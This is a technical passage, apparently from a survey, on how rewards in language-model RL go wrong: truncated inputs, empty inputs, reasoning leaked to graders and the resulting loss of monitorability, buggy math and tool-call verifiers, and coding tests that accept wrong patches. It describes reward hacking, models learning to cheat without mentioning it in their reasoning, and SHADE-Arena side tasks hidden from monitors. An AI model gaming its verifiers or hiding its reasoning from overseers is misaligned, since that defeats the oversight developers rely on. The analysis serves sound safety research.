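| APPS, response | The policy could write at most 384 tokens | Dense programs that people find hard to check |

The 482-token limit was far below the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2, the model in the paper, accepts. To measure the effect, the reviewers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. It did not in 86 to 88 percent of cases. GPT-4o is a fairly reliable judge here, since it answered 92 to 95 percent of the questions correctly from the full story.

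With two options, a guess is right half the time, and a reward model without the story can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Choosing the correct letter therefore earns little or no extra reward on average. The policy can still raise its score by changing the wording of its argument, so training reinforces that. Giving the full story to only one of the two models would not have helped much. The reward model could have used it to penalize wrong answers, but the policy would still have lacked the information to avoid most of them. If only the policy had the story, it could have found the right answers but would have gained little by giving them, because the reward model still could hardly recognize them.

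The evidence on the programming task is weaker. The share of prompts that lost text is about 35 percent in the review's summary but roughly 30 percent in its detailed count. The reviewers did not retrain a model on this task, and said they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect there. The released code also lacks the supervised fine-tuning step, so they could not tell whether the model had learned from truncated programs.

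For their corrected run on QuALITY, the reviewers used the general reward model and made three main changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens; gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model; and had the policy write its justification before its answer. To isolate the effect of providing the full story, they then ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompting but shortened the policy's stories and withheld them from the reward model again.

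| Run | Accuracy before PPO | Accuracy after PPO | Did accuracy fall as the reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | about 52% | about 50% | Yes |
| Corrected | 49% | 72% | No |
| Ablation | not stated | little above chance | No |

The training curves in the review's appendix instead show accuracy in the corrected set-up rising from 36 to 70 percent. The initial 36 percent is below chance, which suggests that many early responses contained no readable answer.

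Comparing the last two rows shows that the missing text accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but not that it caused the reward hacking. The review's summary attributes the simulated reward hacking entirely to the missing information, yet accuracy did not fall in the ablation, where the information was also missing. The new model or the new prompting must have made some difference, and the reviewers did not test the two separately. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance is still learning something other than how to answer correctly.

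Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in popular training libraries such as trlx, and that many companies can't afford the long inputs that the largest AI developers use. They said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and pointed out that earlier research on debates between models had also kept the full text from its judges. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. The reviewers answered that the judges in the earlier research had other information to rely on, and that the paper mentioned neither the truncation nor the missing story.

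The reply is more convincing for cuts to the reward model's input than for cuts to the policy's. People approve work without reading every source, so it is reasonable to study judges who lack the story. But in most such situations, the author of the argument has read the source. A policy that can produce the right answer but misleads its judge is a more worrying finding than one that never had enough text to be right. The paper also described its set-up as standard practice, so the undisclosed cuts depart from the written description even if some were deliberate.

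The reviewers accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They did not repeat the paper's experiments with human judges or retest the task-specific reward model. Each run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, and they could do only one at a time. So the corrected result is good evidence that the original set-up prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

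### Empty input: every reward is zero

The loss of input is more complete in a task written for Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark that tests AI agents on command-line work. The task uses rllm, an open-source framework for training language agents with reinforcement learning. A bug in the data transformation code empties the content before the reward function receives it, so every reward is zero. The task is a constructed exercise, so it doesn't show how common such bugs are in rllm or in real training runs.

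Real code could easily develop the same fault. One component might store the response under one name while the next looks it up under another and defaults to an empty string. The verifier then correctly finds no answer in the empty string and returns zero for every response, so under GRPO the policy learns nothing from the task.

The resulting flat curve looks like that of a policy facing problems it can't solve. Testing the reward function alone would not distinguish the two cases, because the function works when it receives text. The auditor has to insert a known correct response where the policy's output normally enters and pass it through the same transformations. If the reward function returns 1 when called directly on that response but the full path returns 0, the fault is elsewhere in the path.

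A reward model would make the bug harder to spot because it assigns a number even to an empty response. If that number were 0.3, the logged average could look normal, but TRL's logged share of groups with identical rewards would still be 100 percent.

Giving the scorer blank text for only some responses can do more harm than giving it blank text for all of them. Many chat formats store a tool call in its own field and leave the message's ordinary content blank. Suppose four rollouts all reach the right answer, but two submit it through a tool call and the scorer reads only the ordinary content. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, and the update makes the correct tool submissions less likely.

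### Too much input: graders that read the reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or CoT, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI, for example, uses it to detect reward hacking in its reasoning models and in the agents it deploys internally. Grading the reasoning could make this monitoring less useful. If a grader penalizes responses whose reasoning describes a cheat, training would favor responses that cheat without mentioning it.

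Ungraded reasoning is still trained. The advantage applies to every token the policy wrote, so reasoning that leads to good answers still becomes more common. Leaving the reasoning ungraded is meant only to keep the score from depending on what it contains.

Google has measured the effect in a small training run outside production. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by a relative 26 percent, while terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run after Google had removed the thoughts from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that exposure caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show how much exposure is tolerable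 in a large run.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes, all in three areas: operating graphical interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which score responses as a reward model does. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

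Anthropic said that it did not know how much this had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also generally more capable, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure. In a more reassuring test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance on math problems, which suggests that it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording.

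Later scans changed the figures and found more affected models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August estimates, shown below. The last column gives the calculated probability that a random sample of 100 episodes includes at least one exposed chain of thought.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance of at least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | over 99% |
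| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a lower bound, and Webull reports that new controls aim to bring exposure below 0.1 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to thezvi, the company now thinks that exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, although it found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

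The idea of checking 100 samples comes from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Redwood argued that reading the exact input to the reward function in 100 random cases would probably have revealed an exposure rate of 8 percent, provided the reader knew to look for reasoning. It estimated that this check would take a few person-hours, and that setting up a lasting process for catching faulty environments would take a couple of person-weeks. As the table shows, a sample of that size would probably have missed the leak in Opus 4.6 if the August estimate is right. An earlier leak in that model affected less than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training, so 100 random samples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

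For checks on a larger scale, Redwood Research suggested changing only the reasoning in saved rollouts and scoring them again. If the score changes by more than the scorer's usual variation, the reasoning is affecting it. This method can cover thousands of rollouts without retraining. A scorer that receives the reasoning but usually ignores it could still pass, but inspecting the scorer's input would catch that case.

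OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company scanned its past runs with a new automated system. The scan found that graders had received reasoning during training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI already had a policy against grading reasoning directly, so the applied reward in these cases clearly differed from the intended one. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

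OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. Redwood accepted two of OpenAI's findings as moderately strong evidence against a large effect. The first was that access to the reasoning had not noticeably changed the grader's scores, and the second was that the models' results on a set of monitorability tests had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI had also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80 percent of the additional concern about deploying these models raised by news of the accidental grading.

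The remaining concern was rare events. If the policy mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered the score only in those, that would be about 15 rollouts per million in the whole run. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss this, because two graders that never read the reasoning may disagree more often than that if their prompts differ slightly. The policy might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research put the chance of such suppression at perhaps 3 percent, but found it worrying because it would hide evidence of misalignment from developers.

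Whether so few examples could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. OpenAI described experiments in which grading had little effect on several properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading had. Redwood found this compelling for the properties tested, but argued that rare admissions of misaligned goals might respond differently. It also noted that some of OpenAI's claims rested on unpublished evidence, so a reader who did not trust the company would have little reason to accept them.

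Redwood Research also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading, since other parts of training may affect reasoning more. Developers train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on the older models' habits. Rewards for the final answer can also change how a model reasons. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that such indirect pressure, more than the accidents, explains why Anthropic's models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

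### How TRL's rewards treat reasoning

TRL's built-in reward functions differ in how they treat reasoning. `accuracy_reward` searches the entire response for a math answer, including any reasoning, so a response that is cut off at the length limit while still reasoning can earn the full reward if it has already boxed the correct answer. `reasoning_accuracy_reward` removes everything up to the tag that closes the reasoning and checks only what follows. If it finds no closing tag, it returns zero, which penalizes unfinished reasoning. But if an earlier step has already removed the reasoning and its tags, the function returns zero for every response, as in the rllm exercise.

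TRL's `think_format_reward` checks that the reasoning has the right tags but does not check the text between them. The library's penalty for overlong responses counts reasoning tokens along with the rest of the response, so it discourages long reasoning but does not directly score its content.

A custom reward function usually receives the response with its reasoning still in the text. If the function forwards that text to a grading model without removing the reasoning, the grader reads the reasoning too. The simplest custom grader in TRL will therefore probably read the reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI treated as an accident. TRL raises no warning, because no setting records whether the user wanted the reasoning graded.

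## Programs that check answers

A scorer that receives the right text can still misjudge it. In RLVR, the scorer is usually a rule-based verifier, a set of hand-written checks. For a math problem, it finds the answer in the response, parses it into a number or expression, compares it with the reference and converts the result into a score. It also needs a rule for answers that it can't parse or that take too long to check.

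### From the response to a score

Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash marks and the answer, as in `#### 18`, and verifiers for that data set search for this pattern. The verifier in Oumi, a training library, is a slightly modified copy of verl's. In its strict mode, it looks for digits, periods and commas after the hash marks, then deletes any dollar signs from what it found. But the search pattern can't match a dollar sign, so the deletion has no effect, and the correct answer `#### $18` counts as no answer.

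A looser search can instead accept wrong answers. XTuner, another library, offers a mode that takes the last number in the response. If the reference is 12, this mode accepts "The total is 15 for the 12 students", even though the response's answer is 15. To save time, XTuner searches only the last 300 characters. A comment in the code describes this as a safe substitute for 300 tokens, but 300 characters of English is closer to 75 tokens. The search can therefore miss an answer that is followed by a long check.

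Parsing turns the extracted text into something a program can compare. Oumi's function deletes commas so that `1,800` becomes 1800, but this also turns `#### 1,2`, a response giving two solutions, into 12, which passes if the reference is 12. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found that punctuation can also cause a false negative in math-verify, Hugging Face's open-source checker for math answers. With a reference of `\frac{1}{2}`, math-verify accepted the identical text but rejected `\frac{1}{2}.`, which only adds a period.

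The comparison often allows for rounding. One of the verifiers in Xin's test tolerates a relative difference of 0.01 percent, so it rejects 101 when the reference is 100 but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Comparison can also fail because the verifier doesn't use the question. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that a rule-based verifier can reject `45^\circ` when the reference is `\frac{\pi}{4}`, though both are correct if the question asks for an angle. In TorchRL, a library from PyTorch, the reward code for competition math uses the optional package math-verify only if it is installed, so the same answer can get different rewards on different machines.

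Bugs can occur when code converts a checker's verdict into a score. Python treats any non-empty string as true, so if a checker returns the text `"False"` and the code only tests whether the result is true, a wrong answer earns the full reward. If the code looks for `"True"` and the checker returns `"true"`, a correct answer earns nothing.

The reward also depends on what score the code assigns when a check crashes or times out. Xin's verifier with the 0.01 percent tolerance uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic math, and it raised an exception on every unreduced fraction in the test. Code that converts exceptions to 0 would then reject `\frac{12}{36}` when the reference is `\frac{1}{3}`. Scoring timeouts as 0 likewise rejects correct answers that take too long to simplify. If the default is 1, a wrong answer can pass when the check crashes or times out.

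Verifiers for tool calls go through the same steps. Suppose the correct call is `{"name": "schedule_event", "args": {"day": "Friday"}}`. These constructed examples show how each step could go wrong:

| Step | Wrong response accepted | Correct response rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Find the call | "I will not send" followed by the correct call: the code extracts the call from the refusal | The correct call: the search stops at the first closing brace and cuts it short |
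| Parse it | `{"day": "Monday", "day": "Friday"}`: the parser keeps the last value, but the calendar may use the first | `"args": "{\"day\": \"Friday\"}"`: the arguments arrive as a string, as some APIs send them |
| Compare it | `{"day": "Monday"}`: the code checks only that a day is present | `{"day": "friday"}`: the code is case-sensitive, but the calendar is not |
| Return a score | `{"day": "Monday"}` earns 0.5 for valid JSON, and later code counts any positive score as success | `{"day": "Friday"}` earns 0.9 after a length penalty, and later code requires exactly 1 |
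| Handle a failure | `{"day": ` raises an exception, and the default score is 1 | `{"day": "Friday"}` meets a timeout, and the default score is 0 |

### When the verifier can't parse the reference

Open R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, once gave every response a reward of 1 if it could not parse the reference answer. According to a comment in the code, this was meant to skip the example. Under GRPO, equal rewards do have that effect on the update, but the responses still counted as correct in the log. Even a plain reference such as `6` failed to parse, because the code looked only for LaTeX.

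Developers discussed several replacements for the reward of 1 that the code gave when it could not parse a reference answer. agulati18 suggested a neutral reward of 0.5, while another user preferred to leave such examples out. Rewards of 0.5 and 1 had the same effect on the update, so the choice between them mainly affected the log. lewtun (2025), in *Fix accuracy reward for math*, replaced the 1 with `None`, explaining that the reward curves had misleadingly shown high accuracy at the start of training only because the code could not parse the references. The same change made the code parse plain numbers.

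TRL's `accuracy_reward` now also returns `None` when it can't read the reference answer, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*. A zero would mean the response is wrong, but without a readable reference the verifier has no evidence either way. Suppose 10 percent of the references are unreadable and the policy solves 60 percent of the other problems. Logged accuracy would be 54 percent if the unreadable rows scored zero and 64 percent if they scored one. With `None`, it is 60 percent, because the trainer leaves those rows out of the average. Returning `None` also keeps the row's place in the list of rewards, whereas skipping the row would make the list too short.

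Under the setting `sum_then_normalize`, skipping a row with `None` produces the same weight update as scoring it 0. Hugging Face's trainer code, *grpo_trainer.py*, converts `None` to a missing value and, under this setting, counts missing values as 0 when it adds up the reward functions' outputs. The total reward in the log also counts the row as 0, so the dashboard in the example would show an accuracy of 0.60 next to a total reward of 0.54. If no function returns a value for a row, the trainer issues a warning but continues.

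This is harmless when the reference is unreadable, because every rollout in the group shares the same reference. But if a custom function returns `None` when the check of a single response times out, rewards of 1, 1, `None` and 0 become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the update makes the unchecked response less likely, as if it were wrong. TRL's other setting, `normalize_then_sum`, computes the group average without the missing value and leaves that response roughly neutral.

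The rule has also changed. In TRL 0.25.0, Hugging Face documented that the function compared unparseable answers as normalized text. Under that rule, rows with answers in words, such as "Tuesday", could train the policy. The new rule removes those rows if the reference doesn't parse. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* sets math-verify to look only for LaTeX in the reference, so a plain `6` needs a LaTeX wrapper first. It also hides math-verify's non-critical log messages, which could include a useful warning about a failed parse.

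### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing looks for bugs by running a program on large numbers of unusual generated inputs. Differential testing gives the same inputs to two programs that should agree and examines where they disagree. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied both methods to verifiers. Ray wrote a buggy and a strict version of each of three verifiers and ran both on the same generated responses. The test used ten random seeds, each drawing a different sample from a larger pool.

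| Verifier | Planted bugs | Wrong responses per seed | Buggy version accepted | Strict version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Takes the first number anywhere; needs no final-answer marker; ignores contradictory answers; accepts nearby values | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| JSON tool calls | Checks only that required keys exist; ignores extra fields; keeps one of two duplicate keys; extracts a call from surrounding text | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
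| Code | Runs only the visible tests; accepts printed text as a result; has no timeout | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

The percentages measure how many of Ray's wrong responses got past verifiers in which Ray had planted bugs, not how often verifiers in real use go wrong. The confidence intervals are narrow (82.4 to 84.1 percent for math), but they cover only the variation between samples from one pool. The zeros for the strict versions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ray designed those versions against the same kinds of error that the generator produces. The tool-call and code samples also contained no correct responses, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored zero on them too.

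Adding the strict checks one at a time shows which of them removed the errors:

| Verifier | False-positive rate as Ray added each check |
|---|---|
| Math | 83% at first; 23% with a required final-answer marker; 23% with a check for contradictions; 0% with tighter number parsing |
| JSON tool calls | 87% at first; 75% with the tool name checked; 37% with argument values; 25% with extra fields; 12% with duplicate keys; 0% with nothing allowed around the call |
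| Code | 55% at first; 26% with printed text no longer accepted; 0% with hidden tests |

The marker and the check on argument values removed the most errors, but this partly reflects the test data. Ray lists eight kinds of faulty tool call, and every drop in the second row is close to a multiple of one-eighth of the cases. The generator probably produced the eight kinds in equal numbers, whereas a policy would mostly produce the kinds that are easy for it to write. The order also matters, because each check can remove only the errors that earlier ones missed. The contradiction check removed none in this sequence, but might have removed some if Ray had added it first.

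Ray also showed, in experiments that used no language model, that simple optimizers would find the bugs. One optimizer kept the response templates that earned high rewards and varied them. Its average reward reached 0.967 against the buggy math verifier, although the strict verifier accepted only 15 percent of its responses. For tool calls, 98 of 100 searches found an exploit within two tries, but the verifier accepts 87 percent of wrong calls, so random guessing would do about as well.

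The replay on existing tools is more informative about software that people use. Ray gave 100 math responses, 60 wrong and 40 correct, to math-verify and to a SymPy-based checker. Both accepted all 40 correct responses, and math-verify also accepted 10 of the wrong ones. All ten contained the reference value in ordinary prose, without the final-answer marker that Ray's format requires. Whether accepting them was an error depends on the intended reward. A developer who only wants the right value somewhere in the conclusion might accept them.

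The SymPy-based checker accepted none of the 60 wrong responses, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, while math-verify could parse 90. This did no harm here because it could parse all 40 correct responses. If a policy wrote correct answers in more varied forms, a narrower parser would reject some of them. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it failed to parse any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little without the share of inputs the verifier could parse and its results on correct responses.

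### The same trade-off in answer extractors

The small GSM8K study described earlier measured this trade-off on a model's own responses. The study prompted the model to put its final answer in answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 then identified the final answer in 500 responses, and the study compared three extractors' results with Claude's. On a separate sample of 50, Claude agreed with the author's labels in 48.

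| What the extractor looks for | Wrong responses accepted (of 360) | Correct responses rejected (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| The reference number anywhere in the response | 57 (16%) | 5 (4%) |
| The last number | 5 (1%) | 12 (9%) |
| The number in the answer tags | 2 (0.6%) | 96 (69%) |

The tag extractor rejected so many correct responses because the model often left out the tags. Training can teach the model to include them. When the study rewarded only the format, the share of properly tagged responses rose from 44 percent to 97 percent within 20 steps and reached 100 percent by step 60. But over 100 steps, accuracy fell from 23 percent to 2.5 percent. The reward curve still looked perfect because the reward depended only on the format.

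Another run rewarded any response that contained the reference number. Its use of tags fell from 39 to 6 percent, while accuracy measured by the last number rose from 26 to 34 percent. Anyone evaluating that model with the tag extractor would have concluded that training had made it much worse. An extractor's error rate therefore depends on the policy and the stage of training, so a check made before the run may not hold at the end. A reward weighted 70 percent on accuracy and 30 percent on format improved both.

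The accuracy figures in these runs come from the last-number extractor, which the study had validated only on the untrained model. Extraction errors could account for part of the collapse in the format-only run, though a ninefold drop is hard to explain by such errors alone. The study also trained a policy with rewards from the last-number extractor, the most accurate of the three. That policy solved 16 of 50 test problems, down from 23 before training, but with so few problems the drop could easily be chance.

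### How often math verifiers reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured the error rates of three widely used verifiers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. GPT-4o decided which responses were correct, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the share of correct responses that each verifier rejected:

| Data set | verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
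|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

False positives were rare, with at least 98 percent of accepted responses correct on every data set. Much of the gap between the verifiers arises because verl's mostly compares strings, while the other two interpret LaTeX. Verifiers also rejected a larger share of correct responses from stronger models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving problems whose answers are harder to check.

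In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses with a boxed answer that Prime Verifier, another rule-based tool, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5 percent, were correct, and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. The paper's abstract describes the 38.5 percent as a share of all model responses, but the team had sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 make up less than 9 percent of the total. On these numbers, the verifier rejected roughly one in ten correct responses, which is in line with the table above.

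The most common cause of false negatives was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. During training on 5,000 hard problems, false negatives made up about 20 percent of all rollouts. The selection of problems may have contributed to this, because the team chose problems with low pass rates, and a verifier that rejects correct answers lowers a problem's pass rate.

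Xin's test needs no judge. It rewrites reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection is certainly an error. From 4,990 answers and 43 kinds of rewriting, including some that deliberately change the meaning, Xin obtained 307,420 verdicts:

| Verifier | Meaning-preserving rewrites accepted | Rewrites with no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 0% |
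| SymPy-based verifier | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 0% |

The SymPy-based verifier accepted every correct answer that it checked without raising an exception, so its effective false-negative rate depends entirely on how the training code handles exceptions. It also accepted 16 percent of the wrong answers that were off by one, including all of those from 10,000 upwards and none below. The other three verifiers accepted no off-by-one answers.

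These acceptance rates depend heavily on the mix of rewrites. About half the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, and these caused 93 percent of the failures in math-verify's default setting. That setting rejected less than 3 percent of the other rewrites. Trimming the answer before checking it may therefore be enough to fix the problem. Such errors may also be less common in training than in the test, because a model that boxes its answer usually puts the period outside the box. Removing the 2,000 synthetic answers makes the top two verifiers swap places, with the SymPy-based one at 88.3 percent and the string normalizer at 87.8 percent, although Xin writes that the ranking is preserved.

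### Language models as verifiers

A language model can work out that 45 degrees and π/4 are the same angle. Huang, Zeng and colleagues therefore tried using a language model as a second verifier, to judge only the responses that Hugging Face's rule-based verifier had rejected. They also tested whether the models they tried would accept obvious nonsense as the answer to 471 problems. The first two columns of figures below are for Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the math sets for the rule-based verifiers.

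| Second verifier | Correct responses rejected | Share of accepted responses that were wrong | Accepts a meaningless symbol such as `{` | Accepts a wrong answer with a persuasive opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.7% | 4.6% | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 6.7% | 4.1% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
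| general-verifier | 2.4% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning the DeepSeek model made it more accurate on ordinary responses but easier to fool. During training, a policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned version by answering with a single symbol or gibberish. An evaluation on ordinary responses alone would have missed this weakness and favored the fine-tuned version. The original model was also vulnerable, but no policy exploited it in the team's runs. The team suspects its policies were too weak to find the exploit. If so, a stronger policy might succeed.

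Larger models were usually harder to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted meaningless symbols in 0.4 percent of cases, but the math-specialized model of the same size accepted them in 18.9 percent. xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the other models in the table write out their reasoning first. Huang, Zeng and colleagues think answering directly makes xVerify more robust, because there is no written reasoning for a persuasive opening to influence. They tested only two models that answer directly, both from the xVerify family, so the difference could also come from xVerify's training data.

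## Test suites and sandboxes as rewards for coding agents

A math verifier compares two answers, but the verifier for a coding agent runs a program, and the policy has usually been able to change the files around that program. A typical task starts with a bug that a project's developers have already fixed. The task builder takes the repository from before the fix and installs it in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, also known as a sandbox. The policy gets the text of the bug report (the issue), then reads files, edits code and runs commands in the container. When it stops, its edits form a patch, and the grader adds tests that the policy hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, called the gold patch. Others pass on both versions and should still pass with the policy's patch. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

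*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training framework for coding agents from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, writes this reward as

r(x, τ) = V_x(s_{T+1})

Here x is the task, τ is a rollout of T turns, V_x is the task's verifier, and s_{T+1} is the state of the repository after the last turn. For a given task, the reward depends only on this final state, so a rollout that works out the fix earns the same reward as one that copies it from somewhere in the container.

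The reward can be wrong for different reasons. Weak tests accept a wrong patch. A leaked answer lets the policy submit a correct patch without solving the problem, so stronger tests don't help. The software may also record an environment failure, such as a container that didn't finish installing, as a score, even though the failure has nothing to do with the patch.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, which people screened for quality. One of its tasks concerns Django, a web framework that mishandled binary data from PostgreSQL databases. The data arrives in a Python type called `memoryview`, and the gold patch converts it to ordinary bytes. Three other patches also pass the tests:

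| Patch | Effect | Behaves like the gold patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Converts the data with a different function | Correct for any content | Yes |
| Returns the fixed text `memoryview` | Correct only for the content that the test happens to use | No |
| Decodes the data as text and encodes it again | Crashes on binary data that isn't valid text | No |

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often tests accept wrong fixes. Rajan asks a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. A patch counts as an exploit only if it passes the tests and behaves differently from the gold patch when run. A task is hackable if its tests accept at least one exploit.

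A program first compares each candidate's changed lines with those of the gold patch, ignoring spaces and comments. If they differ, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. The script runs twice on the gold patch, to discard inputs whose results vary between runs, and then once on each candidate.

Rajan started with the first 50 tasks in the data set and dropped one whose gold patch did not pass. The attacking model received the issue, the failing tests that the fix should make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labeled as the answer it must not give. It could propose up to three patches per task.

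| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch (of 49) | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It doesn't measure how often a policy in training would find exploits. Such a policy normally can't see the gold patch or the hidden tests, which makes its search harder, but it also gets far more than three attempts.

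Without the comparison, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6 percent, because three of its 14 tasks had passed only with the gold fix. The problem was worse when Sonnet 5.5 could not see the gold patch. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the real fix, and it described one of them as the "minimal true fix". When a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. The model may also have memorized some of these fixes, since the issues are public.

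Some of the exploits are debatable because the gold patch is not the only correct patch. In another Django task, the issue complains about an empty list. One patch handles only an empty list, while the gold patch handles any empty collection. Rajan's method counts this as a difference, but a maintainer might have accepted the patch. Rajan also read all the passing patches from the Sonnet 4 run and found a clear hack in 8 of the 49 tasks, or 16.3 percent. Nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches, so the stricter figure for those runs is the share that differ from the gold patch on a case from the issue. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

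Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. The gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all tasks on which the attacker could pass the tests by any means, so most of it reflects how easy a task is to pass. With the three attacker runs pooled, hackability itself still had a modest effect (p = 0.014), but 35 of the 39 passable tasks were hackable, which left only four with sound tests for comparison.

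### Wrong fixes in training data

An attacker shows which wrong patches could earn a reward. To find out which ones did, Rajan applied the same comparison to SWE-smith, a collection of tasks whose builders inserted bugs into working code. They released 5,016 rollouts they had used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept only rollouts whose patches passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward even though the fine-tuning was supervised.

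Rajan ran 873 patches from 12 repositories, one per task. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the gold fix on some input, and 169 (19.4 percent) did so on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9 percent of all 873 patches), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included the order or format of the output. A second model, which did not see the first review, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4 percent counting only patches that both models marked as wrong, or 10.5 percent counting those that either model did.

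One of the wrong fixes checks for the test's random seeds and looks up the answers in a table. This looks deliberate, but other wrong fixes could easily be ordinary mistakes. One patch makes a syntax-highlighting library load only 400 of its 589 language definitions, and another removes the HTTPS and signature checks from a login service. Training on any of these patches reinforces bad code, whether or not the model was trying to cheat.

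Two other public training sets gave lower rates:

| Training data | Patches run | Differ on a case from the issue | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | not stated | 2.3% |

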